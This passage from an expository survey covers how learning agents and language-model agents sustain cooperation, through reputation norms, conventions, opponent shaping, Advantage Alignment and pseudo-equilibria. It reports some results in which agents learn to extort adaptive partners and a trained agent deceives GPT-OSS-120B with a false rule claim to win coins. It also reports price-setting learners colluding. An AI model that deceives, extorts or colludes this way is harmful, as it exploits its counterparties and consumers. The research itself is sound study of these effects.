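Geng and colleagues show that learning agents can sustain cooperation under all eight norms if δ > c/b and players almost always see each other's reputations. In simulations, agents that began by always defecting could learn to cooperate under each norm.

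In this model, however, the norm is fixed in advance and everyone sees the same reputation. If Carol and Dave used different members of the leading eight, they could disagree about a player who helped someone with a bad reputation. Carol might then refuse to help that player, and Dave might see her refusal as exploitation. Players can use a norm of judgement to decide whom to punish, but only if they share it.

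### Agents that always cooperate

A simpler idea is to place a few unconditional cooperators in a group and hope that the others follow their example. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, tested this in 108 public goods games, each with ten agents and ten rounds. Zero, one or two of the ten agents were simple programs that contributed everything they had in every round. The rest ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, with one model per game.

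The other agents chose what share of their wealth to contribute. The experimenters tripled the pot and divided it equally, so each unit paid in returned 0.3 to the contributor. They also varied whether agents saw individual contributions or only the average, and whether agents knew the game would end after ten rounds.

Without fixed contributors, the share contributed started at around 55 per cent and fell by about 3.1 percentage points per round. Adding one fixed contributor raised this trend by 2.9 points per round, and adding two raised it by 4.3 points, so that contributions rose over time. Showing individual contributions had about the same effect as adding one fixed contributor.

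To find out why, Hu and colleagues asked each agent to predict the average contribution of the others. When fixed contributors were present, agents gave 4.1 percentage points less relative to their own predictions. Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents were free-riding on reliable contributors, and that total contributions rose only because the group around each agent had become more generous.

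Part of this fall may be arithmetic. Suppose every ordinary agent contributes half its wealth and predicts the others correctly. With two fixed contributors in the group, an ordinary agent's nine groupmates contribute 61 per cent on average, so an agent that still contributes half falls 11 points short of its prediction even though its behaviour has not changed. A fall in this measure is therefore not enough by itself to show that the agents became less willing to cooperate.

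In a final round, each agent played once with nine strangers and no fixed contributors. Agents from groups with fixed contributors gave no more than agents from groups without them, so the fixed contributors' example did not create a lasting habit of giving. GPT-4.1 was a partial exception, as it gave more after playing in a group with two fixed contributors and visible individual contributions. The result is weaker evidence about reciprocity, because an agent with a sound reciprocal rule also has no reason to contribute in a game it will play only once.

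The fixed contributors did not change the incentives either. An agent lost 0.7 on each unit it contributed, whether the group had zero, one or two fixed contributors. The fixed contributors also never gave less to a group that exploited them. They may help a group expect cooperation, but something else has to reduce the payoff from defecting.

### How conventions form and tip among language models

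Agents can also develop conventions without a designer. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents remembered their last five interactions but did not know they belonged to a larger population.

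With three of the four models, all agents were using the same letter within 15 population-wide rounds. The fourth, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents almost always kept a letter that had just succeeded and switched after a failure. This behavior is enough to spread one letter through the group.

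Groups of agents settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference at first. Llama 3.1 agents chose M 51 per cent of the time in their first interaction and 56 per cent by their third. The bias came from how they responded to mixed experiences. An agent that failed with M and then with Q returned to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Testing individual agents before they had any history would not have revealed this bias.

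Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the losing letter. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 per cent, or about one agent in 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the population had adopted. In one case, Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without any of these added agents. In a similar experiment with people, the tipping point was about 25 per cent.

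When agents already prefer certain names, their agreement can look more like negotiation than it is. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a similar naming game with twelve open-weight models, ten of which formed conventions. With five of these, agents matched in all of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, these five needed 75 to 129 interactions to establish a convention instead of 50, but still settled on the same name. Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled their lists, though their agents also always settled on A when they could choose from the whole alphabet.

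In both experiments, all agents in a population used the same model. Agents built on different models may have different preferences, so these results do not show how easily a mixed population would agree. Small changes in presentation can also affect whether agents agree. When Bin Tareaf gave one model, Phi-3, its persona description as a table instead of a sentence, the share of runs that produced a convention fell from 90 per cent to zero.

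An agent in a naming game gains immediately by doing what its partner expects, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it gains immediately by defecting. Bin Tareaf ran the same models in a naming game and a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Qwen3-4B formed a naming convention in every run but never cooperated in the dilemma. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated in 94 per cent of rounds but never formed a naming convention under the standard prompt. An agent's ability to agree on a name is therefore poor evidence that it will cooperate when it could gain by defecting.

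## Training agents that sustain cooperation

A designer can write a rule for the donation game by hand, such as win-stay lose-shift. In a fishery or a negotiation, cooperating takes a long series of small choices that nobody has labelled as cooperative, so developers usually train agents by reinforcement learning instead. Agents that each maximise only their own reward usually end up defecting against each other, even when the payoffs could support cooperation.

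### Why independent learners defect

An independent learner treats its partner as part of the environment. It tries different actions and does more of whatever earned more. Suppose its partner in the running example cooperates with probability p after the learner cooperates and with probability q after it defects. Cooperating costs the learner 1 now and raises its expected payoff in the next round by 3(p − q). At δ = 0.9, this is worthwhile only if

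0.9 × 3(p − q) > 1, or p − q > 0.37.

An untrained agent acts almost at random, so it is about as likely to cooperate after its partner defects as after its partner cooperates. Its partner therefore does better by defecting and learns to do so, and the agent learns to defect for the same reason. Neither becomes responsive enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, tested such learners under conditions that favoured cooperation. Every game started from mutual cooperation (CC) and continued with probability 0.95 after each round. The agents used memory-one rules, so they could have learned tit-for-tat, grim trigger or win-stay lose-shift. They learned by policy gradient, which makes an action more likely the better it turns out. Pairs cooperated reliably only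 when the payoffs made cooperation the better choice even in a single round, which means the game was no longer a social dilemma.

Evolving populations can escape defection because mutants appear with a complete reciprocal rule and gain a lot when they meet each other. A learner can't escape this way because it changes its rule in small steps and has no such mutants to meet.

Selfish learners also failed to cooperate in the Coin Game from the previous section, where they grabbed every coin and averaged 2 points per game. When Lerer and Peysakhovich instead rewarded each agent with the sum of both players' points, the agents left each other's coins alone and averaged 68. But these agents cooperated unconditionally, so against a selfish partner they averaged −56 while the partner got 109.

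### Building reciprocity in

Lerer and Peysakhovich combined the two kinds of training in an agent that, like the tit-for-tat agents in the previous section, switches between a cooperative and a selfish policy.

Whenever the partner's action differs from the one the cooperative policy would have chosen, the agent simulates the rest of the game many times, half of them starting with the actual action and half with the cooperative one. The difference in the partner's average reward between the two halves is the partner's gain from deviating. When the partner's total gain exceeds a set threshold, the agent plays selfishly just long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained, then cooperates again.

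In the Coin Game, two such agents averaged 63 points each. When paired with one of them, a partner that always cooperated averaged 65 points and a selfish partner averaged 32. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried an agent that treated any unexpected action as a defection and never forgave it. Two of these agents averaged only 2 points, because they punished each other for harmless differences in how they crossed the board. Agents that judge a partner by its gains avoid this problem.

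A new learner trained against a frozen copy of the switching agent learned to cooperate, whereas one trained against an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it. But the method requires knowing the partner's rewards and having an accurate simulator. Replacing the simulator with learned value estimates is difficult because cooperative agents never take each other's coins, so their training has no examples of what taking one would earn. To provide such examples, Lerer and Peysakhovich needed to add a second round of training that included selfish and random moves.

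### From always defecting to win-stay lose-shift

Independent learning can find cooperation without any built-in reciprocity. Bertrand and colleagues proved this for Q-learners playing against copies of themselves. A Q-learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted payoff from taking action a in state s and choosing the best-looking action from then on. After each round, it updates the estimate for the action it took:

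Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + δ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the payoff, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state, and α is the learning rate. The learner then takes the action with the higher estimate, unless it explores by choosing the other one.

In the proof, both players share one set of estimates, start in DD and initially defect in every state. The table shows one example step by step, using the running payoffs, α = 0.1 and no exploration.

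| Estimated value | At the start | After 19 rounds | After 41 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect after DD | 6 | 4.96 | 4.96 | 4.96 |
| Cooperate after DD | 5 | 5 | 11.36 | 11.51 |
| Defect after CC | 18 | 18 | 11.86 | 11.86 |
| Cooperate after CC | 12 | 12 | 12 | 20 |

At first the players defect every round and earn nothing, so the estimate for defecting after mutual defection (DD) falls towards 0. After 19 rounds, this estimate drops below the one for cooperating, and both players cooperate.

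The agents now follow a rule called lose-shift, cooperating after DD and defecting after CC, so they alternate between the two states. In this cycle, defecting after CC is worth only 9.47, and its estimated value falls from 18 towards that number. After 22 more rounds, the estimate drops below the estimate for cooperating after CC, which has not changed from 12.

From then on the players cooperate after both DD and CC, as win-stay lose-shift requires. The estimated value of cooperating after CC rises towards 20, and the players do not leave this strategy again.

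The argument depends on optimistic starting values. The estimate for cooperating after DD must start above 0, or the players would never try it. The estimate for cooperating after CC must start between 9.47 and 20. If it started at 9, the players would alternate between DD and CC forever. The proof also requires the estimate for cooperating after DD to start below 9.47, and the estimate for defecting after DD to start below the estimate for cooperating after CC.

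Developers cannot set these values directly in a neural network, so Bertrand and colleagues suggest first training the agent on random play. In the running example, this gives estimates of 15 for defecting and 14 for cooperating in every state. The estimate for cooperating after DD is outside the range in the proof, but with α = 0.1 and no exploration, the players still reach steady cooperation after 21 rounds. The neural networks that Bertrand and colleagues trained this way learned win-stay lose-shift after about 6,000 steps.

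A second theorem shows that players who sometimes explore will very probably learn either win-stay lose-shift or lose-shift, if their learning and exploration rates are low enough. Lose-shift players, however, cooperate only half the time. In simulations with δ = 0.6, players that explored 20 per cent of the time never learned to cooperate.

Win-stay lose-shift players also defect after CD and DC, but the players in the proof do not learn this from experience. Without exploration, two copies always choose the same action and never reach those states, so they would defect there only because they started out defecting in every state. With exploration, the proof relies on the assumption that the estimates for those states hardly change. Bertrand and colleagues note that the proof does not cover players with separate tables. In earlier simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn, such players moved between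 several strategies but mostly played win-stay lose-shift.

### Which rules learners can settle on

Geng and colleagues give a general test for whether a set of rules is stable under learning, which amounts to the one-shot deviation check from the section on payoffs with ties excluded. The rules are stable if the prescribed action is strictly best for every agent in every state, because small errors in the agents' estimates do not change which action looks best. The agents keep acting the same way, and their estimates return to the correct values. If any prescribed action is strictly worse than an alternative, learners cannot settle on those rules.

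The result applies to Q-learning with a low learning rate and to actor-critic learning, in which an agent stores its policy separately from its value estimates. Win-stay lose-shift passes in the running example because following it is strictly better than deviating in all four states. Tit-for-tat fails because forgiving a defection yields a higher payoff than retaliating. Even at δ = 1/3, where tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect, it fails because the two actions give equal payoffs.

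Grim trigger also passes, but it becomes unstable when agents are very patient and rarely explore. After mutual defection, a patient agent gains by cooperating, because its partner might explore in the same round, which would start a long spell of cooperation.

Always defecting passes the test at every δ, so the test identifies strategies where learning can stop but doesn't predict which one agents will learn. Geng and colleagues ran 100 simulations with b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.999, in which agents began by always defecting but learned win-stay lose-shift. The agents could leave a stable pattern because each update used a batch of only 64 rounds, so their estimates varied randomly between batches. This noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size.

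Geng and colleagues varied the batch size in a stag hunt, a one-round game in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Agents stopped defecting sooner when batches were smaller, and the calculated rate of switching falls exponentially as batches grow. Developers who use large batches to make training smoother may therefore make it harder for agents to stop defecting.

Learners can also choose between complete strategies instead of single actions. When Geng and colleagues gave agents 100 strategies to choose from, the agents moved from always defecting to tit-for-tat and then to generous tit-for-tat. After that, the most common strategy kept changing, but cooperation stayed close to 100 per cent. These agents avoided the initial problem that independent learners face because they could compare complete reciprocal strategies without building one step by step.

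### Exploration in a shared network

Exploration is harder to manage when many agents learn together. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) trained 900 agents on a grid, all using a single neural network, a common way to save training time. Each agent played a donation game with its four neighbours, with cost D and benefit 1 + D, and saw only their last actions and its own. After 95,000 training steps, they switched off learning and measured cooperation for 5,000 steps.

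Cooperation fell steadily as D rose from 0.1 to 0.4 or as agents explored more during training, with 30 runs for each setting. The running example corresponds to a harsher D of 0.5.

The network's estimates remained stable, but the difference between the values of cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero. The agents still chose somewhat randomly during the measurement, so the fall in cooperation may partly reflect near-random choices rather than a learned preference for defecting.

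The shared network also had no information about how much the agents were exploring or how far training had progressed. When Weng and Lee added both to the state, cooperation no longer fell with exploration. Adding only one helped at some levels of exploration but not at others.

Weng and Lee also split the agents into ten groups with separate networks. High levels of exploration then did less damage, but these agents cooperated much less overall. Cooperation counted as collapsed when it fell below 15 per cent in the grouped version and 55 per cent in the shared one, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer grouping.

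### Shaping what the partner learns

LOLA, one of the training methods in the previous section, takes a different approach called opponent shaping. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced it in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner raises

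V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here Δθ₂ is the step that the partner would take if it were an ordinary learner with learning rate η, and ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂. Because this step depends on θ₁, the LOLA learner can influence it. Stastny and colleagues write out the resulting update, which with learning rate α is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁V₁ + αη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first gradient term is the ordinary learning update. The second combines how much the partner's parameters affect the agent's return with how the agent's parameters change the direction of the partner's learning.

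In 50 training runs on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat. The test by Geng and colleagues shows that ordinary learners cannot settle on this rule, because retaliating lowers their own return. LOLA agents also take into account the benefit of teaching their partner to cooperate.

LOLA requires access to the partner's parameters or a model of them, and it assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner. This assumption is wrong when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) tries to remove this inconsistency, and describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because they expect to shape their partners without being shaped in return. LOLA agents may also move away from outcomes that should be stable.

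Another weakness is that LOLA's results depend on how a network encodes its policy. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) addresses this by limiting how much the agent's behaviour changes at each step, instead of how much its parameters change. *LOQA* (2024) shapes the partner's action values, on the assumption that the partner prefers actions with higher values.

**Advantage Alignment**, developed by Juan Duque and colleagues, builds on the same assumption but needs only a small change to ordinary policy-gradient training. It uses advantages, which measure how much better or worse a round's actions turned out for an agent than it could expect on average in that state. In round t, ordinary training makes agent 1's action more or less likely according to its own advantage A₁(t). Advantage Alignment replaces this with

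A₁(t) + βδA₂(t) × [δA₁(t − 1) + δ²A₁(t − 2) + …].

The sum in brackets measures how well agent 1 has done recently, with more weight on the latest rounds, and β sets the strength of the added term. The term favours actions that help agent 2 if agent 1 has been doing well, and actions that hurt agent 2 if agent 1 has been doing badly.

A simplified version of the running example shows how this produces reciprocity. Suppose that, counting only immediate payoffs, defecting has an advantage of 0.5 for the agent and −1.5 for its partner, and cooperating has the opposite values. Suppose also that the partner's last action put the agent 1.5 above or below its average. With β = 1 and δ = 0.9, looking back one round, the totals are:

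| Agent's action now | Partner cooperated last round | Partner defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −0.5 + 1.8 = 1.3 | −0.5 − 1.8 = −2.3 |
| Defect | 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3 | 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3 |

Training therefore pushes the agent towards tit-for-tat. If β were below about 0.27, it would push the agent towards defecting in both cases. But if β is very high, the agent can increase the added term by making itself do badly.

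### Reinforcement learning of language models

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that language models' earlier training does not protect them from learning to defect, even though they often start out cooperative. They trained small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each playing against itself and maximising its own reward. The models became greedy in all three games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every model's average reward started above the reward for mutual defection and then drifted down to it.

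In the game Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. The players exchange messages, and then each proposes how many coins to keep. If both ask for all ten, they get five each. They do best over time by revealing their hands and giving every coin to whoever values it more, which earns each player an average of 50 per round. Ordinary learners told the truth about their hands and then demanded all the coins.

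Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, with Advantage Alignment. They also trained cooperative agents on the sum of both players' rewards. The table shows the average reward per round in Trust-and-Split over eight training runs.

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two sum-of-rewards agents | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum-of-rewards agent with ordinary learner | 17.5 | 50.6 |
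| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent with ordinary learner | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent with sum-of-rewards agent | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agents gained most of the benefit of cooperation with each other and lost little to greedy partners. They also took some advantage of partners that cooperated unconditionally. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments, they averaged 2.96, where mutual cooperation earns 3. When Piche and colleagues set β to 0, every run ended in mutual defection and the average was 1.

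Agents also trained with earlier versions of themselves as partners. Without these partners, agents became greedy in a game of dividing hats, books and balls, and their average reward fell from 111 to 83. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

A harder test is to train a new agent specifically to exploit a frozen one. Piche and colleagues did this in Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the new agent began to exploit it, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and gave up coins. New agents trained against frozen Advantage Alignment agents found no better strategy than cooperating. The comparison is not quite even, because only the Advantage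 Alignment agents had been trained on this game before being frozen.

Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs became greedy, which accounts for much of the gap between 41.6 and 50. The method also failed in all three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, which began to produce malformed text. Piche and colleagues used the same settings as for Qwen, so better settings might have prevented this.

### Training against varied partners

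The shaping methods above rely on assumptions about how the partner learns or chooses its actions. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) replaced these assumptions with a wider range of partners. They trained agents on a 100-round donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a memory-one agent whose five probabilities of cooperating were all random. The agent wasn't told which kind of partner it had, but it could use the whole history of the game to work this out. In 10 runs with each of two learning algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

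Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps and tested each one separately:

1. **Adaptation.** Agents trained only against random memory-one partners learned to identify the partner's rule during a game and switch to the best response.
2. **Extortion.** New agents trained against a frozen copy of an adaptive agent learned to extort it. Because the frozen agent adjusted to whatever paid best, they could lead it to cooperate on unequal terms.
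3. **Cooperation.** When two extortionate agents trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more. This happened first within single games, and training then reinforced it.

Agents in the mixed group go through these steps together. They must stay adaptive to do well against random partners, which makes them susceptible to pressure from other learners.

Two variations ended in mutual defection. In one, agents trained only with another learner, so they had no need to adapt to different partners. In the other, agents still met the random partners but knew from the start who they were playing, including the exact probabilities of a memory-one partner. They did not have to work out the partner's rule during the game, so they did not develop the adaptability that makes extortion possible. This supports the idea that adaptation matters as well as a variety of partners. The result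 of the first variation is less clear for one of the algorithms, because Weis and colleagues also changed the data they used to pretrain its network.

In the third step, some extortionate pairs using the simpler of the two algorithms, a standard actor-critic method, started cooperating but later returned to defection.

### Choosing a training method

The methods differ in what a developer has to know about the partner, as well as in how much evidence supports them.

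| Method | What training requires | Main cost | Not yet shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play Q-learning | Two copies with shared estimates, optimistic starting values and little exploration | Low in small games | A proof for separate learners |
| Switching between two trained policies | The partner's rewards and a good simulator | Repeated simulations during play | Teaching a new learner to cooperate outside the Coin Game |
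| LOLA | The partner's parameters, or a model of them | Grows with the square of the number of parameters | Use on large language models |
| Advantage Alignment | The partner's rewards during training | About the same computing time as ordinary training | Success with language models in larger groups or outside the Qwen family |
| Varied partners | Random partners that the agent has to identify for itself | About 800,000 games for the more complex algorithm | Success beyond the two-player prisoner's dilemma |

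A company that trains both agents can easily have them share rewards, but competing companies may refuse to do this. Training against varied partners doesn't require shared rewards, though the evidence for it comes from a single simple game. Developers need to test each trained agent separately, whichever method they use, because the same method can produce an agent that reciprocates in one run and a greedy one in the next.

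## How learned cooperation comes to depend on a particular state

Training can also produce agents that cooperate reliably, but only under the conditions in which they trained. This limitation is a fault, but dependence on the state is not in itself a fault, because all reciprocity depends on the state. For example, a win-stay lose-shift player cooperates after CC and defects after CD, yet two such players return to cooperation from any of the four states.

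### Too little exploration

Suppose two Q-learners play the one-round donation game over and over without seeing any past moves. Each keeps only two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Neither can reciprocate, since neither knows what the other did, and defecting always earns 1 more. Yet Geng and colleagues show that the pair can spend most of its time cooperating, in a cycle:

1. While both cooperate, each sometimes defects at random and earns 3. Its estimate for defecting rises until it exceeds the one for cooperating.
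2. The first agent to reach this point starts to defect regularly. Its partner now gets −1 for cooperating, so it soon defects too.
3. Defecting now earns both agents 0. They update this estimate in most rounds, so it falls quickly. They rarely try cooperating, so that estimate stays close to its value from when the partner cooperated.
4. Cooperating soon looks better again, and both return to it at about the same time.

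Geng and colleagues call this pattern a pseudo-equilibrium. With small learning steps, the cycles shrink until the two estimates are practically equal, although defecting remains the better action throughout.

The agents are misled because they compare rounds in which they cooperated with rounds in which they defected. The two kinds of round look equally good if the partner's cooperation rate is higher by c/b, or one third, in the first kind. The partner is not responding to the agent, but both tend to be in the same phase of the cycle. Random moves weaken this link. If each agent picks an action at random with probability ε, the difference in the partner's cooperation rate can be at most (1 − ε)². The pattern therefore requires (1 − ε)² > c/b, or

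ε < 1 − √(c/b),

which is about 0.42 in the running example. The table applies the formula of Geng and colleagues to agents that start with optimistic estimates.

| Exploration rate ε | Time in which cooperating looks better | Cooperation rate, random moves included |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| 0.1 | 97.0% | 92.3% |
| 0.3 | 84.6% | 74.2% |
| 0.4 | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 25.0% |

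The bound does not contain the discount factor δ, so a developer can check for this kind of cooperation by setting δ to 0. If agents still learn to cooperate, reciprocity cannot be the reason, because they give later rounds no weight. Raising exploration above the bound also ends this kind of cooperation, but enough exploration can destabilise real reciprocity too.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) earlier found the same mechanism and an equivalent bound. In their game, two players each decide whether to keep two dollars or invest them in a shared pool, which grows by a factor of g before they split it equally. At g = 1.5, the incentives match the running example. At g = 1.8, agents are certain to learn to defect only if their exploration rate is at least about 0.67, but researchers usually set it to 0.1 or less.

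Banchio and Mantegazza call the link between the agents' estimates spontaneous coupling, because it arises even though the agents explore independently. They trace it to each agent learning quickly about the action it currently prefers and slowly about the other one. An agent that updates its estimates for both actions at the same speed learns to defect. It can equalize the speeds by also updating its estimate for the unused action, using the payoff that action would have earned against the partner's actual move. An agent with memory would also need to know the state that the unused action would have led to.

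During training, one agent's defections soon lead the other to defect, so coupling can look like retaliation in the training log. The resemblance disappears when the policies are frozen, because an agent without memory then keeps the same preferred action whatever its partner does. If that action is to cooperate, a partner who always defects can exploit it indefinitely.

In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) studied even simpler learners called bandit algorithms, which average the payoffs each action has earned so far. The algorithms had no information that another player existed. When both agents used the same deterministic algorithm, they always ended up cooperating. Two such agents make the same choice in every round, so their averages never include the payoffs from one agent defecting alone. In the running example, those averages would be 2 for cooperating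 and 0 for defecting.

Agents that kept exploring at random never settled on cooperation in the long run. When exploration faded away, the outcome depended on chance events during learning. Developers have good reason to let exploration fade, because an agent learning alone then eventually chooses the best action almost all the time.

The two kinds of learner update differently, which probably explains why the result for constant exploration appears to contradict the pseudo-equilibrium. A bandit that averages all its past payoffs gives each trial of a rare action more weight than each trial of a common one. This probably evens out how fast it learns about each action, which Banchio and Mantegazza's analysis requires for agents to learn to defect.

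### Training that always starts from cooperation

Many training games restart from the same state. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's test of selfish learners, for example, every game began from mutual cooperation. When agents cooperate under these conditions, frequent restarts can hide their inability to restore cooperation after it breaks down.

Two players who use the version of grim trigger that looks only at the previous round, and who get one move in a hundred wrong, cooperate in about 72 per cent of their moves if the game restarts from mutual cooperation (CC) every 20 rounds on average. In one very long game they cooperate in only 1.5 per cent, so most of the cooperation in the short games comes from the restarts.

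Lerer and Peysakhovich distinguish between a best response from a given starting state, which has to be optimal only in the states that play goes on to reach, and a perfect best response, which has to be optimal from every state. Training from a single starting state puts little pressure on an agent to learn a perfect best response, particularly once exploration has faded. A sharp fall in cooperation when games become longer, or when they start from CD, DC or DD, indicates that the agents depended on the starting state.

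Whether learners cooperate can also depend on the policies they start with. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) examines a game in which the players' actions change their environment. When the game has several stable outcomes, learners move towards the one whose basin of attraction contains their starting policies. Cooperation in one training run may therefore be due more to the starting policies than to the training method, so developers should repeat training from varied starting policies.

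### Beliefs that play never tests

Two players can also cooperate because each is wrong about the other. Suppose both always cooperate in the repeated donation game, but each believes its partner plays grim trigger. At δ = 0.9, each expects 20 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so cooperating is the best choice given that belief. The partner cooperates in every round, as expected, so nothing corrects the mistake. A player who always defected would actually earn 30, because its partner would keep cooperating.

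Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced self-confirming equilibrium for such cases in 1993. Each player chooses the best strategy given its beliefs, which are correct about everything that happens on the path of play but may be wrong about what would happen off it. The two players in the example are therefore in a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

A learner's value estimates can serve as these beliefs. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) analyses firms that set prices by Q-learning and remember the prices from the previous round. The firms experiment for a limited time and then always choose the price with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate starts at 0, the firms can keep charging a high price because they never learn that undercutting is profitable.

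The same thing can happen in the donation game. Suppose both players start in CC with all their estimates at 0 and a learning rate of 0.1. If both happen to cooperate in their only round of experimentation, the estimate for cooperating after CC rises to 0.2. The estimate for defecting stays at 0, although defecting would earn 3 immediately. Both players therefore cooperate forever once experimentation ends.

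Chica and colleagues prove that this kind of lock-in has a positive probability by considering a single path, on which every firm happens to charge the high price throughout the experimental phase. Their lower bound does not show that lock-in is common, and a longer experimental phase makes that path less likely. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so chance can lock in either outcome. Michael Rothschild found a similar result in an older economic model of a single seller, who may settle on the wrong price even after experimenting optimally, because the seller learns about a price only by charging it.

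The firms' value tables can also encode a grim-trigger strategy, which punishes undercutting and is subgame-perfect if the firms are patient enough. Chica and colleagues distinguish this from naive collusion, in which firms charge the high price regardless of what happened before. Naive collusion is a Nash equilibrium only if the high price is also an equilibrium in a single round. Constant high prices are consistent with both strategies, but forcing one firm to undercut would show whether the others respond and whether undercutting is profitable.

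Learning only from recorded games makes the problem harder to correct. *Self-Confirming Transformer for Belief-Conditioned Adaptation in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a network that learns from these records to predict an opponent's action and choose its own. Training penalises errors in both, to try to make the agent's policy consistent with its beliefs. But if every player in the records always cooperates, there is no evidence of how an opponent would respond to defection.

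### Cooperating only while the environment is good

In the shared-resource game from earlier sections, the benefit of cooperation is b₁ while the resource is productive and b₂ once a defection has degraded it. Cooperating only while the resource is productive requires δ > c/b₁, and cooperating in both states requires δ > c/(b₁ − b₂).

The rule with the lower threshold is also the fragile one. The table compares the two rules with b₁ = 3, b₂ = 1.5 and c = 1. The last row uses the exact conditions that Geng and colleagues derive for learners that explore.

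| | Cooperate only while productive | Cooperate in both states |
|---|---|---|
| δ required without mistakes | Above 1/3 | Above 2/3 |
| Player's total after the resource degrades, δ = 0.9 | 0 | 18.5 |
| Share of rounds with a productive resource, 1% mistakes | 0.5% | 98% |
| δ at which the rule is stable under learning, ε = 0.1 | 0.38 to 0.96 | Above 0.74 |

One mistake degrades the resource. Players who cooperate in both states restore it in the next round, and each loses 1.5 in payoff. If players instead stop cooperating once it is degraded, they can restore it only when both cooperate by mistake in the same round. When each player gets one move in a hundred wrong, this happens once in 10,000 rounds on average.

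The fragile rule also has an upper limit on δ, for the same reason that grim trigger becomes unstable when learners are very patient. Geng and colleagues show that the two cases are mathematically equivalent. In their simulations with b₁ = 5, b₂ = 2 and δ = 0.999, agents that always defected at first consistently learned to cooperate in both states.

Larger groups may have to rely on the fragile rule of cooperating only in the productive state. Geng and colleagues analyse a public goods game in which each defector makes degradation more likely and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. With multipliers of 2.8 in the productive state and 1.2 in the degraded one, and δ = 0.9, cooperation in both states is stable only in groups of up to four. Cooperation only in the productive state is stable in groups of up to 18, because a defector risks losing cooperation permanently. Cooperation in a group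 of ten can therefore be stable but unlikely to survive its first accident.

Starting the agents with a degraded resource exposes this rule. Agents that cooperate in both states need another check, because they don't punish defectors themselves and rely on the resource degrading to make defection unprofitable. A permanent defector playing against such an agent averages 1.5 per round, less than the 2 it would earn by cooperating. If the resource never degraded, the defector would earn 3 per round. The tester should therefore vary how the environment responds as well as the starting state.

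### When it helps to know the state of the environment

Hiding the environment's state would prevent agents from making their cooperation depend on it, but it can remove a useful signal. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) simulated populations in which players copied more successful strategies. All players remembered the previous round, but only some populations could also see which of two states the environment was in. In the main examples, the benefit of cooperating was 1.8 in the good state and 1.3 in the poor one, the cost was 1, and 1 per cent of moves went wrong.

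In the first example, any defection in the good state led to the poor state for exactly one round. Players who could see the state learned to cooperate, while those who could not mostly defected. Ordinary win-stay lose-shift fails here because a defector gets 1.8 and then 0 before cooperation resumes, which is more than the 1.6 a player gets in total from cooperating in both rounds.

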